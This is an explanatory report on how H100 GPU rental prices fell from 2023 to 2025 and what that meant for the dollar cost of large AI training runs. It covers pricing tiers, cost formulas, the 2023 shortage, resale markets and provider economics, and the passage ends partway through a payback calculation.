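# The 2024–2025 fall in GPU rental prices and the dollar cost of frontier-scale training runs

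## How GPU time is priced and how a training run becomes a bill

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Training a large AI model consists almost entirely of such calculations, which developers run on thousands of GPUs. Some developers own their chips, but many rent them by the hour. From 2023, the main chip in this rental market was Nvidia's H100. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers of computing time, published a price history with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. It lists one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour per chip in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. Prices rose again in 2026. A large training run takes millions of chip-hours, so a one-dollar change in the hourly price changes the cost of the run by millions of dollars.

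### Why a run needs thousands of chips

The H100 is part of Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. According to Nvidia, the main server version has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts. It usually comes in machines with four or eight GPUs.

Even eight GPUs are far too few to train a large model, partly because they don't have enough memory. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The parameters and the running records kept for them during training can fill 10.8 terabytes, the entire memory of 135 H100s. Time is the harder limit, because a single H100 at realistic speeds would need nearly 1,700 years for a training run of GPT-4's size. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train its Llama 3 405B model.

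Developers split the model and its training data across these chips, which exchange results continually, so a slow connection or one failed machine can delay all the others. Patel and Nishball calculated that in a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with network links that each last five years on average, the first link would fail after about 26 minutes. Anyone who rents chips for training therefore also rents the network that connects them, and the price depends partly on that network's quality.

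Most newcomers can't afford to buy the equipment outright. Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) that in August 2025 a server with eight H100s cost a large cloud company about $190,000, or $250,000 with storage, networking and other items. At that rate, a cluster of Meta's size would cost half a billion dollars.

### Who rents out GPUs

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out GPUs alongside storage, databases and other services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, are newer companies whose main business is GPU rental. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai list chips from many different owners in one place. Renters sometimes become sellers too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* includes accounts of customers who divided up their rented clusters and sublet the pieces in early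 2026, when chips were scarce.

Nearly all of these sellers charge for time. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2025), in *Agora*, point out that two customers can rent the same machine for the same hour, use very different amounts of its capacity, and pay the same. A training team pays for the full hour even if its chips spend half of it waiting for data.

### On-demand, spot and contract prices

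The on-demand price is the posted hourly rate for a chip that the customer can start and stop renting at any time. The spot price is the rate for spare capacity, which the provider may take back at short notice or which sellers auction on a marketplace. The contract price is a negotiated rate for capacity reserved for a fixed term, usually one to five years.

The gap between them can be very wide. *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on training image generators with spare chips, gives prices for eight-H100 machines at three hyperscalers on a single day, June 9, 2026. Per GPU-hour they work out as follows:

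| Provider | On-demand | Spot |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $6.88 | $1.78 |
| Google | $11.06 | $4.98 |
| Microsoft | $12.29 | $2.27 |

The most expensive of these hours cost almost seven times as much as the cheapest. Even for the same type of pricing, rates differ between hyperscalers and neoclouds. In September 2026 the neocloud RunPod listed on-demand H100s at $1.99 to $3.49 an hour, while Microsoft charged $6.98 for a machine with one H100, according to *AquiLLM* (2026). Amazon's on-demand rate was $6.88 per GPU, but it rented them only in groups of eight, so the smallest possible purchase was $55.04 an hour. Part of the gap is due to differences in hardware, because Nvidia makes several versions of the H100. The NVL version, for instance, has a peak speed about 16% below that of the main one.

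Spot capacity is cheap because the customer bears the risk of losing it. *ShuntServe* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that H100 spot machines in one Amazon region were available only 28.64% of the time over six days in March 2026. Spot prices also fluctuate. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) reports that, over ten days on Vast.ai, the median price of an A100 (Nvidia's previous main AI chip) was only about 60% of the 90th-percentile price. A single-GPU machine does not reliably cost less per chip than a larger one. *RLBoost* (2025) gives regional averages on Amazon's spot market of $1.76 an hour for a single H100 and $2.53 per chip in a machine of eight, but in the June 2026 snapshot the prices were $2.47 and $1.78.

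Networking is another reason that a $2 quote for a single spot chip is weak evidence of what 10,000 connected chips cost for a large training run. Google's full eight-H100 machine has four dedicated 200-gigabit connections for traffic between machines, plus a fifth for general use, while its two-H100 machine has a single 50-gigabit connection. *RLBoost* recommends small machines like the latter for generating a model's practice answers, which each machine can do on its own, but considers them poorly suited to training spread over many machines.

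### Short, middle and long terms

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by length of commitment. The shortest category covers on-demand, spot and contracts under three months. Much of this is leftover capacity, although companies such as RunPod and Lambda have built a business on it. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices. They cut them when too many chips are idle and raise them when every chip is in use and seems likely to stay that way, so posted prices stay flat for months and then change suddenly. SemiAnalysis therefore treats the share of chips in use as a better measure of on-demand demand. For example, it recorded on-demand H100 prices of $2.20 to $3.00 from October 2025 through January 2026, and in February the chips were sold out. Over that last month, one-year contract prices rose from $1.50–2.05 to $1.80–2.35.

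Mid-length GPU rental contracts run from three months to a little over three years. Smaller AI labs and companies that build AI products do much of their renting on these terms. Most neoclouds want at least a year's commitment and prefer two or three. SemiAnalysis regards the one-year contract as the most sensitive sign of shortage because it reflects both demand from ordinary customers and overflow demand from the biggest buyers.

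The large AI labs dominate the longest contracts, which run four to five years. They reserve clusters that draw 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 chips of Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, and they have a say in the design. The neocloud can then borrow against the signed contract to pay for the hardware. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs as the customer and passes the capacity on to a lab, so the neocloud can borrow on the strength of the hyperscaler's credit.

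Contract customers usually pay part of the price up front, typically 25%, and cannot leave if prices fall. In return, they get a lower hourly rate. The size of the discount is hard to determine from outside because the two sides negotiate in private. McDougall and colleagues describe the capacity that frontier labs buy as "priced by the deal rather than the meter". In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) asked cloud providers for custom quotes and found that real prices could be substantially lower than listed ones. They based their own estimates on the listed price for a three-year commitment, which they considered closest to what a developer would actually pay, even for a shorter term.

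All this makes price histories easy to misread. A chart that starts with a hyperscaler's on-demand price and ends with a neocloud's one-year contract price would show a steep fall even if no seller had changed a price. Blended indexes have a milder form of the same problem, and they disagree partly because they combine prices differently. SemiAnalysis's composite, which combines cloud and marketplace prices with the firm's contract surveys and gives hyperscalers extra weight, was $2.82 in January 2026, well above the top of the firm's range for one-year contracts.

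### From arithmetic to dollars

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers). To turn that into a bill, divide by the number of operations that a chip completes in an hour, and multiply by the hourly price:

**cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Cottier and colleagues estimate cloud costs essentially this way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, did the same for many of OpenAI's models when it estimated the company's spending on computing.

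NVIDIA advertises a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the H100 at 16-bit precision, the usual number format for training. The chip reaches that speed only on "sparse" arithmetic, where it can skip numbers that are zero. Ordinary training is dense, and Jeong and colleagues list the dense peak as 989 trillion. Putting the advertised number into the formula therefore wrongly halves the estimated bill.

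Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, some work is repeated, and machines break down. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. Patel and Nishball reported 40% at 16-bit precision for the largest H100 runs of mid-2024. Software has improved since the H100 came out. In their later benchmarks, training GPT-3 on 128 H100s reached 34% with Nvidia's January 2024 software and 54% with its December software. They also measured about 54% for Llama 3 405B on clusters of up to 2,304 chips. But those tests ran on Nvidia's own cluster, and Meta got 41% when it trained the model on 16,000 chips, dropping to 38% in a later phase with longer texts. For a newcomer with a big rented cluster, 40% looks like a fair estimate, perhaps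 a little generous.

At that rate one GPU-hour yields 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600, or about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP. Two sizes of run are useful yardsticks. One is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4. The other is 10^26 FLOP, a threshold in several laws on advanced AI. Dividing each by the hourly yield gives the number of H100-hours, and the result shifts a good deal with utilization:

| Utilization | FLOP per GPU-hour | GPT-4-size run | 10^26 run |
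|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.07 × 10^18 | 19.7 million hours | 93.6 million hours |
| 40% | 1.42 × 10^18 | 14.7 million hours | 70.2 million hours |
| 50% | 1.78 × 10^18 | 11.8 million hours | 56.2 million hours |

In the middle row, each extra dollar in the hourly price adds about $15 million to the cost of a GPT-4-size run and about $70 million to that of a 10^26 run. Training in 8-bit numbers would lower both totals, provided the lower precision does not harm the model. The chip's peak dense throughput doubles at that precision, so GPU-hours would fall by more than 40% even at the 35% utilization that Patel and Nishball reported for 8-bit training in 2024.

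The 14.7 million H100-hours are best read as the GPU time that a run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would take on H100s, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the older A100 and the size of its run is an outside estimate. Patel and Nishball put the run at about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP on some 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, or 43 to 48 million A100-hours. These figures are consistent with one another, since they imply a utilization of 40 to 44% relative to the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, but that doesn't confirm them. Epoch AI bases its own estimate for GPT-4 on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and classes it as "speculative", a category with error bounds of a factor of 31 in either direction.

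Few real bills are available to check estimates based on cloud prices. Meta's log for OPT-175B, a 2022 model, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues had estimated $1.5 million, about a quarter too low. For BLOOM, an openly published model of similar size, they estimated $1.99 million, about two-thirds more than the roughly $1.2 million suggested by its share of the project's budget. The method prices only the final run, without the experiments and failed attempts before it. It also estimates what a renter would pay, which across the models they studied was about twice as high, on average, as the cost of owning the hardware for the length of the run.

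Of the many H100 prices, the contract price matters most to a newcomer, because a large run needs so many chips at once. Based on the hour totals, finishing a GPT-4-size run in 100 days takes about 6,100 H100s running continuously, and a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 29,000. Leftover on-demand capacity rarely comes in blocks that large, and providers take back spot machines too often. Most sellers of contract capacity want a commitment of at least a year. Spread over a full year, the same two runs would occupy about 1,700 and 8,000 chips.

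## 2023: the H100 shortage and the $8 hour

In 2023, a newcomer could rarely rent thousands of connected H100s on any terms. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on A100s, in November 2022, and the first H100s reached the market the following March. In *$2 H100s*, a 2024 article on the market's rise and fall, Eugene Cheah recalls that the H100 was sold as offering three times the performance of an A100 for twice the price. Startups hoped that a large cluster of the new chips would let them overtake OpenAI, and investors gave them the money to try.

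### Who wanted the chips

In *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, Pascal (2023) estimated demand that August with help from AI founders and executives at GPU clouds. OpenAI might want 50,000 H100s, Meta 100,000 and the chatbot startup Inflection 22,000. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle might want 30,000 each, and the smaller GPU clouds 100,000 in total. Four other AI companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, might want 10,000 each. The total is 432,000 chips, worth about $15 billion at $35,000 each. By comparison, Nvidia's data-center business had brought in $4.28 billion from February to April. Pascal called the numbers guesses. They count some chips twice, once for the cloud that buys them and once for the lab that rents them, and they leave out Chinese companies.

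The shortage itself created some of the demand, because companies ordered chips before they had a use for them, fearing there would be none later. Even the biggest buyers ran short. One of Pascal's anonymous sources described Microsoft employees queuing for GPU time the way people queued for university mainframes in the 1970s.

### What held up production

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured the H100, could make enough of the processors themselves, but it lacked capacity for a later step called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which mounts a processor and its memory side by side on a shared base. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a sudden threefold rise in demand for this step, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). Shilov's *TSMC* (2023) reported that in September 2023 the company expected the bottleneck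 to last another year and a half. The H100's memory was also hard to make, and Pascal believed that Nvidia bought most or all of it from one supplier, SK Hynix. A finished H100 took about six months to produce, so new orders could not relieve the shortage quickly.

Pascal thought Nvidia handled the shortage mostly by choosing who would get the chips, though to some extent it also raised prices to bring demand down to supply. Nvidia wanted to know which company would use the chips, and a cloud that brought in a promising AI startup could get extra chips for that customer. Nvidia also seemed to favor clouds that were not designing rival chips. CoreWeave, in which Nvidia had invested, got more H100s than Google's cloud did.

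Pascal estimated that a startup ordering 5,000 H100s in August 2023 could expect most of them within four or five months and the rest after about six. An August report in the Deccan Herald describes longer waits, of nine months for startups backed by the investment firm Index Ventures and almost a year in some other cases. Eric Jonas, who was starting a drug discovery company, needed only 64 GPUs for six hours at a time, but said there was "literally no capacity."

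Buyers of the hardware waited too. UBS analysts put the delay between ordering and delivery at 8 to 11 months in late 2023, according to TechSpot. By February 2024, the delay had fallen to three or four months.

### Did an H100 cost $8 an hour?

Cheah writes that H100 rentals started at about $4.70 an hour but the chips "were going for over $8". He does not name a seller, a contract length or a number of chips, so the claim is hard to check directly. Prices posted by sellers that year give some idea of how plausible it is.

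Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2023), opened its H100 machines to all customers on July 26. That autumn, Fudzilla reported on-demand prices for AWS and Voltage Park, a new GPU cloud. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gave AWS's price for a three-year commitment. Other prices come from CoreWeave, Lambda, and *H100 GPU Cloud Availability and Pricing*, a survey that found no H100s at AWS and so probably predates the July launch.

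| Seller | When in 2023 | Terms | Price per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Autumn | On-demand, eight GPUs | $12.29 | Fudzilla |
| AWS | Autumn | Three-year commitment, eight GPUs | About $5.40 | *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* |
| CoreWeave | Autumn | On-demand | $4.76 | CoreWeave |
| CoreWeave | Around midyear | Largest reservation | $2.23 | *H100 GPU Cloud Availability and Pricing* |
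| Lambda | Spring | On-demand, one GPU | $2.40 | Lambda |
| Lambda | Later in the year | On-demand, one GPU | $1.99 | Lambda |
| Lambda | Later in the year | Clusters of 64 or more | $1.89 | Lambda |
| Voltage Park | Autumn | On-demand, one to eight GPUs | From $1.89 | Fudzilla |

An on-demand H100 could cost less than $2 or more than $12 an hour, depending on the seller. Lambda's single GPUs were the PCIe version of the H100, a plug-in card slower than the main version, but that explains only a little of the price difference. None of these sellers listed a price of $8, though AWS charged more than that for hourly rentals.

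Availability varied as much as price. The survey found that Lambda would start a single H100 immediately, while CoreWeave required approval first and Google had none. Cheah writes that in 2023 H100s cost $8 an hour "if you could get them". A startup that needed several hundred connected chips within weeks may well have paid that price to someone with a cluster ready.

Negotiated prices appear to have been much lower. SemiAnalysis puts the middle half of one-year contracts at $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023, slightly below the range for the first half. In December, Patel and Nishball (2023) wrote in *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* that the best deals were around $2 and that they had seen "desperate folks get fleeced for more than $3". They probably would not have described prices above $3 that way if $8 had been common at the GPU clouds.

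Contract renewals suggest the same thing. SemiAnalysis heard in early 2026 that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at exactly the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. One-year contracts cost $2.00 to $2.70 that March, so the original rates on those deals were probably well below $4.

SemiAnalysis's composite index was $6.62 for the second half of 2023, close to Cheah's figure. But hyperscaler prices like AWS's $12.29 pull the index far above what contract customers paid.

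The $8 figure is best read as a peak price that some buyers paid for scarce capacity at short notice. It was not typical. The October 2025 contract price of $1.70 was 79% below that peak, but 43% below $2.98, the midpoint of the one-year contract range in late 2023. In 2023, a GPT-4-size run on H100s would have cost about $118 million at $8 per GPU-hour, or about $44 million at $2.98.

### Three to five years, paid in advance

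Many startups could not get even the typical contract price without a long commitment. According to Cheah, the older GPU providers pushed for contracts of three to five years at $4 an hour or more, with 50% to 100% paid up front. They had rented out GPUs to cryptocurrency miners and remembered how quickly prices fell when that boom ended.

At $4 an hour, 1,000 H100s cost $105 million over three years, so a startup would have to pay at least $53 million before it trained anything. Paying in advance also raised the real price above the quoted one. For a company that borrows at 13% a year, paying for three years at $4 on the first day costs as much as paying about $4.85 month by month.

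Other accounts suggest that terms this harsh were toward the upper end. Pascal describes new AI companies signing three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million for anywhere from a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. At $4 an hour, $50 million would pay for only about 475 chips over three years, so his figures better fit a rate of $2 or less. CoreWeave's customers signed for four years on average and prepaid 15% to 25% of the total, according to Lockwood. Their contracts were take-or-pay, so they owed the money whether or not they used the chips. Lambda let customers prepay anything from nothing to the full amount, with the hourly rate depending on their choice, according to a later price list, *Train & fine-tune models on a GPU cloud built for AI workloads*. Small startups without a credit record probably had less room to bargain.

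They signed because a long contract moved them up the queue. Cheah recalls that image-generation startups in particular paid high prices to be first onto a new cluster. A company that finished its model early could show it to investors and raise its next round, which might be worth far more than the savings from waiting for cheaper chips. Some of those customers later stopped needing the capacity and resold it.

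San Francisco Compute began as an attempt to avoid such a contract. Its founders had wanted to build a music generator but could not find affordable computing time on acceptable terms. In July 2023 one of them, posting as flaque in *Show HN* (2023), offered short rentals for less than $2 an hour on a cluster of 512 H100s that the founders did not yet have. Once the company had a cluster running, it quoted about $2.5 million for 1,024 H100s for a month, or $3.34 per GPU-hour, in *A supercomputer built for startups*. Other providers would rent a cluster of that size only for a year or more, at about $25 million a year, or $2.79 per GPU-hour, so renting by the month added about 20% to the hourly price.

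The company said its competitors insisted on long deals because these made loans cheaper, protected the provider if rental prices fell, and brought in advance payments from customers, which reduced the amount the provider had to borrow.

### The returns that drew in new providers

Cheah puts the cost of installing an H100 in a data center at $50,000 or more, not counting electricity and cooling. At $4.70 an hour, a chip rented around the clock brings in $41,172 a year, enough to recover $50,000 in less than 15 months. Patel and Nishball estimate that hosting a server with eight GPUs costs $1,871 a month, or about $2,800 a year per chip. With hosting included, payback takes just under 16 months, and it stays within 18 months if customers rent the chip at least 88% of the time.

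After that, Cheah writes, each GPU earned its owner more than $100,000 a year. This can't be right at the prices he gives, since even $8 an hour comes to only $70,080 over a full year. The mistake doesn't affect the payback calculation, but it is a reason to treat his other round numbers with care.

Cheah reports that Nvidia's marketing assumed rents of $4 per GPU-hour for four years, which comes to $140,160 per chip, or 2.8 times the installation cost he uses. Tunguz (2024) quotes Nvidia telling investors in May 2024 that each dollar spent on its equipment could earn a cloud company $5 in rent over four years. At $4 an hour, that return requires equipment to cost about $28,000 per GPU. Pascal's 2023 prices for complete eight-GPU servers were $300,000 to $380,000, or $37,500 to $47,500 per GPU, so the same rent would return $3 to $4 for each dollar spent. All of these calculations assume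 full occupancy and an average rent of $4 an hour over four years. Cheah's own model more cautiously assumes that rents gradually fall by half over five years, but it still gives annual returns of more than 20% for a chip that starts at $4.50 an hour.

Renting out H100s could be profitable at much lower prices. Patel and Nishball calculated that even a fairly poor operator, borrowing at 13% interest, could provide an H100 for $1.525 an hour, including all costs. At $2 an hour, which they considered a good deal for the customer, the operator would still keep almost a quarter of the rent.

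Their breakdown also shows why companies with little experience could compete with Amazon. Hosting makes up 42% of the monthly cost of an ordinary server without GPUs, so a hyperscaler's efficient data centers give it an advantage. The chips in an H100 server are so expensive that hosting is only 21% of the cost, so wasting electricity added little to a newcomer's total costs. Newcomers also needed less software, since customers who train models have little use for the databases and other services of a general cloud. They mainly needed money and an allocation of chips from Nvidia.

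Many companies raised money to buy GPUs. By the end of 2023, Patel and Nishball had seen funding proposals from more than a dozen new GPU clouds. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion to build a cluster of 45,000 Nvidia GPUs. Cherney and Tong (2023) reported in *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips* that Voltage Park had bought 24,000 H100s with funding from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. If customers rented all of these chips around the clock at Voltage Park's lowest advertised price of $1.89 an hour, the company would earn about $397 million a year, enough to cover the $500 million purchase in 15 months before hosting and other costs. Voltage Park did not expect to have all of its chips running until about February 2024, and GPUs from many other delayed shipments also came online that year.

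## 2024: resold capacity and new GPU clouds bring the price to $2

The H100 shortage eased early in 2024 as new chips began to arrive sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*, citing The Information, describes companies that resold H100s or cut their orders because unused chips were expensive to keep. Customers paid more attention to price and looked for smaller clusters. Waiting times later fell to 8 to 12 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop* (2024). Some developers of large language models still faced delays of several months in February because they needed tens of thousands of chips.

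### Prices through the year

Cheah writes that H100s cost about $2.85 an hour at several providers at the start of 2024, though he doesn't give the terms. A contract announced that January had a similar price. Bit Digital (2024), a cryptocurrency miner that had started renting out GPUs, said one customer would pay more than $50 million a year for 2,048 GPUs on three-year terms, which is at least $2.79 per GPU-hour.

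In June the customer agreed to double its order. Bit Digital put the whole contract at about $275 million over three years, or $2.56 per GPU-hour. If the price of the first 2,048 chips stayed the same, the added ones were priced at no more than about $2.34. The customer later gave up the second batch, and in January Bit Digital (2025) replaced it with an 18-month contract for 464 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Both sides were therefore willing to sign at $2.34 in mid-2024, though probably nobody paid that price.

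Short rentals got cheaper much faster. Cheah found that by August, a customer bidding at auction for a small block of H100s for days or weeks could pay $1 to $2 an hour. At the beginning of October, *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) noted "meaningful declines" in on-demand prices in the past month alone. Later that month, users of the technology forum Hacker News discussing Cheah's article quoted an average of $0.95 an hour from the home page of the marketplace San Francisco Compute (SF Compute) and $4.49 from Lambda for H100s in a networked cluster.

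| When in 2024 | What | Terms | Price per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | H100s at several providers | Not stated | About $2.85 | Cheah |
| January | 2,048 H100s | Three-year contract | $2.79 | Bit Digital |
| June | 4,096 H100s | Three-year contract | $2.56 | Bit Digital |
| August | Small blocks of H100s | Auction, days to weeks | $1 to $2 | Cheah |
| October | H100s on SF Compute | Marketplace average | $0.95 | Hacker News |
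| October | Lambda's H100 clusters | Posted price | $4.49 | Hacker News |
| December | 576 H200s | Two-year contract | $2.00 | Bit Digital |

Cheah estimated that prices were dropping by 40% a year or more, especially for small clusters. But his starting price is what providers generally charged, and his final price comes from auctions of small blocks, so part of the drop reflects the difference between those markets. Bit Digital's average three-year price fell by only 8% between January and June. The auctions were also a small part of the business. Most GPU rental happens under negotiated contracts of at least six months, according to SemiAnalysis.

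The $0.95 average is the least reliable figure in the table. One Hacker News user objected that SF Compute kept its prices artificially low by admitting only a limited number of bidders to a private trial. Another suspected that prices this low were promotional. Cheah replied that SF Compute now listed its price publicly and was not the only seller charging so little.

### Why a $4 hour sells for $2

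Cheah's article is the best-known explanation of the fall. Willison (2024), who linked to it on October 11, identifies him as the founder of Featherless, which runs AI models for customers. Featherless rents its GPUs, so it gains when rents fall, and Cheah advised readers to rent H100s rather than buy them. His business also gave him an unusually good view of the market, because most providers showed their full prices only to customers who logged in or asked for a quote.

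His explanation starts with the startups that had signed long contracts in 2023, often paying in advance. When they finished training their models or gave up on them, they still had the chips.

Suppose a startup has paid $4 an hour in advance for one H100 for a year and finishes its model after six months. Renting out the remaining 4,380 hours at $2 an hour would bring in $8,760, while leaving the chip idle would bring in nothing. Holding out for $3 would bring in more only if the startup could rent out the chip for more than two-thirds of the remaining time. The $17,520 it paid for those hours doesn't affect the choice, because that money is spent either way.

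An owner of chips can charge almost as little, since switching them off saves little more than the electricity. One Hacker News user estimated the electricity cost at about 20 cents per GPU-hour. The user assumed an average American price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour and allowed 400 watts for the H100, 200 for its share of the server and 600 for cooling. The main server version of the H100 can draw 700 watts, which raises the cost to about 31 cents if cooling increases in proportion.

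At least a few owners seem to have sold near that floor. In Village Global's *Evan Conrad on the AI Compute Bubble*, SF Compute's chief executive recalls H100s trading on his marketplace for 40 cents an hour. The sellers had built clusters without signing customers first. After paying 31 cents for electricity, they would have had 9 cents an hour left toward a chip that had cost tens of thousands of dollars.

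SF Compute itself started as a reseller. In Latent Space's *SF Compute* (2025), Conrad says that his startup signed a one-year lease, planning to use one month and sublet the other eleven. The lease cost about $500,000 every 30 days, roughly what the company had in the bank. If it had failed to fill the cluster in any month of its first year, it would have gone bankrupt. The company paid month by month, so even a holder that had not prepaid could end up selling at whatever price it could get if it could not cancel its lease.

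Resale spread as marketplaces made it easier, and the clouds that had insisted on three-year contracts now had to compete with their own customers. Cheah names RunPod, Together AI, Vast.ai and SF Compute as the main outlets, and says a typical seller had 64 to 512 underused GPUs. Most sellers chose to undercut the large providers to be sure of a customer. Some sold at a fixed rate, while others used auctions or open listings, which pushed prices down further. Conrad told Latent Space that on his marketplace the price drops until nearly every working chip is in use.

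Midha and Harris (2024), who invest in AI startups, warn in *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile* that a startup with a long contract can be stuck paying tens of millions of dollars for GPUs it doesn't need. They add that a startup with a popular product can use the chips to serve its customers once training is over. The pressure to resell therefore fell mainly on companies whose models had few users.

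Cheah doubts that all of these sellers were in trouble. Many had used their early access to a cluster to train a model and raise more money, so their investors had already got what they paid for, and any income from selling the leftover hours was extra.

### Where the surplus came from

Resale made it possible for H100s to sell for less than they cost, and sellers had to go that low because buyers were scarce. Much of the surplus came from the delays of 2023. Conrad told Latent Space that new clusters had been stuck for lack of cables, network cards, generators or data-center space, even when the chips were ready. Suppliers solved those problems at about the same time, so the clusters came online together. Companies had also ordered more than they wanted, hoping to get a reasonable share, and then received the full order. Cheah adds that waits of six months or longer gave customers time to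 change their plans, so some paid for hardware they no longer needed when it arrived.

Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, explain the 2024 decline more simply, by rising H100 production and, late in the year, customers' plans to move to Blackwell. They reject the word "collapsing" and call the fall a reasonable result of better supply. They say their price model predicted it in April 2024, with an error of 2 to 3%. Their firm sells that model to subscribers, so it has a reason to describe the fall as orderly. Still, extra production probably matters more than Cheah allows, since resold chips had to be manufactured first.

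By March 2025 more than 100 companies rented out GPUs, and Patel and colleagues called it "a buyers' market". In October 2024, Patel and Nishball were tracking a couple of dozen emerging clouds that had little capacity and little experience of running data centers. Most had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had not yet installed any, and they paid more to borrow than their larger rivals. The new supply at the time was mostly in small and medium clusters, usually of 2,048 GPUs or fewer.

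Venture capital firms added a little more capacity. Some built clusters for the startups in their portfolios and rented them 512 or 1,000 GPUs for short periods, at well below the usual price, in return for shares. Because of the shares, these hourly rates can't be compared with what other customers paid. Midha and Harris describe one such program, Oxygen, at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

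New clouds had trouble keeping their prices up because their customers cared about little besides price. Conrad explains this by comparing GPUs with ordinary processors. A payroll company rents enough processors to run its website and gains nothing from more, so it doesn't mind paying its cloud extra for good software. A company that trains AI models can nearly always use another GPU, so it looks for the seller that gives it the most chips for its budget. On a $1 billion order, a 10% price difference is $100 million, and the customer could hire engineers to replace the cloud's software for much less.

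Some clouds had planned to charge a high hourly price at first to cover the losses they expected later. Conrad gives the example of a cloud selling GPU time for $5 that costs it $1.50 to provide. Competition pushed those clouds into short contracts at low prices, which lenders considered the riskiest business and charged the most to finance. SemiAnalysis describes similar competition lasting until late 2025. Operators cared most about keeping their chips busy, to earn what they could before a newer generation made them less valuable.

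### Fewer customers for medium-sized clusters

On the demand side, Cheah says fewer companies wanted to train a model from scratch. By his account, training a model with seven billion parameters or more took at least 16 eight-GPU machines, or 128 chips. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a smaller amount of new data, usually took one machine and rarely more than four. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, made fine-tuning the obvious choice for a small company. Meta's Llama 3 405B and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V2 were roughly as capable as GPT-4. Few startups could hope to beat them, and investors mostly stopped funding new ones that wanted to try.

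Midha and Harris agree that open models saved other developers a great deal of computing. Meta and others had in effect given away millions of dollars' worth of GPU time. But Llama 3 can only have contributed to the later part of the fall in prices, because Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, when H100s already rented for about $2.85 an hour. Earlier open models may have had a similar but weaker effect.

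Running open models also created demand for GPUs. Cheah expected this demand to keep growing, but Conrad thought it was still very small in April 2025. He estimated that about ten H100 machines, or 80 chips, could handle all the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. His estimate is rough and leaves out companies that run open models on their own hardware, but 80 chips would not have made up for the demand lost when even one startup stopped training from scratch.

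To show how bad the imbalance was, Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world would want 128 or more H100s for training from scratch at any one time, while more than 50 clusters of that size existed. On Hacker News he said he was sure there were more than 100 such clusters, though he admitted this would be hard to prove. He doesn't explain how he arrived at these counts. Even if they are right, they don't measure how much capacity was idle, because one large developer can fill several clusters and many small customers can share one.

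The largest developers were also leaving the rental market, according to Cheah. Meta, xAI and (through Microsoft) OpenAI were spending billions of dollars to build their own clusters because the ones they could rent had become too small. Buying also looked better in their accounts, since a company can list its servers as assets but must record rent as an expense. The clusters they no longer needed went back on the market.

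This part of the explanation is only half convincing, because the biggest companies were still renting on an enormous scale. Patel and Nishball reported in October 2024 that Microsoft was paying neoclouds about $200 million a month for GPU time, even though it had its own data centers and staff to run them. At $2.50 an hour, that would rent about 110,000 H100s around the clock. However, a startup with 512 spare chips had little to offer companies renting at that scale.

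The last cause Cheah gives is competition from cheaper chips for inference, the work of running a finished model. Nvidia's L40S had a third of the H100's performance at a fifth of its price, or about 1.7 times the performance per dollar. It was a poor choice for training across many machines, but inference on smaller models doesn't need many machines. AMD and Intel also sold chips that cost less than an H100 and had more memory. Cheah's company found in tests that they worked well in a single machine, with minor software problems in training. Old graphics cards from cryptocurrency mining could handle the smallest models. Cheah gives no figure for how much work moved to these chips, so their effect on H100 rental prices is hard to judge.

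Conrad told Latent Space that customers wanted more GPUs than ever and that there was a surplus because supply had grown faster than demand. His view fits the Microsoft figure, and it is compatible with a weaker market for the few hundred chips that a typical small lab might once have rented. He was cautious about all such theories, including his own, and he has an interest in the subject because his marketplace depends on people continuing to rent.

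### When an H100 stops paying for itself

Cheah also used his five-year model to work out what the fall meant for someone buying H100s in 2024. In the model, a $50,000 GPU is always rented and its rental price gradually halves, so the owner sells 43,800 hours at an average of three-quarters of the starting price.

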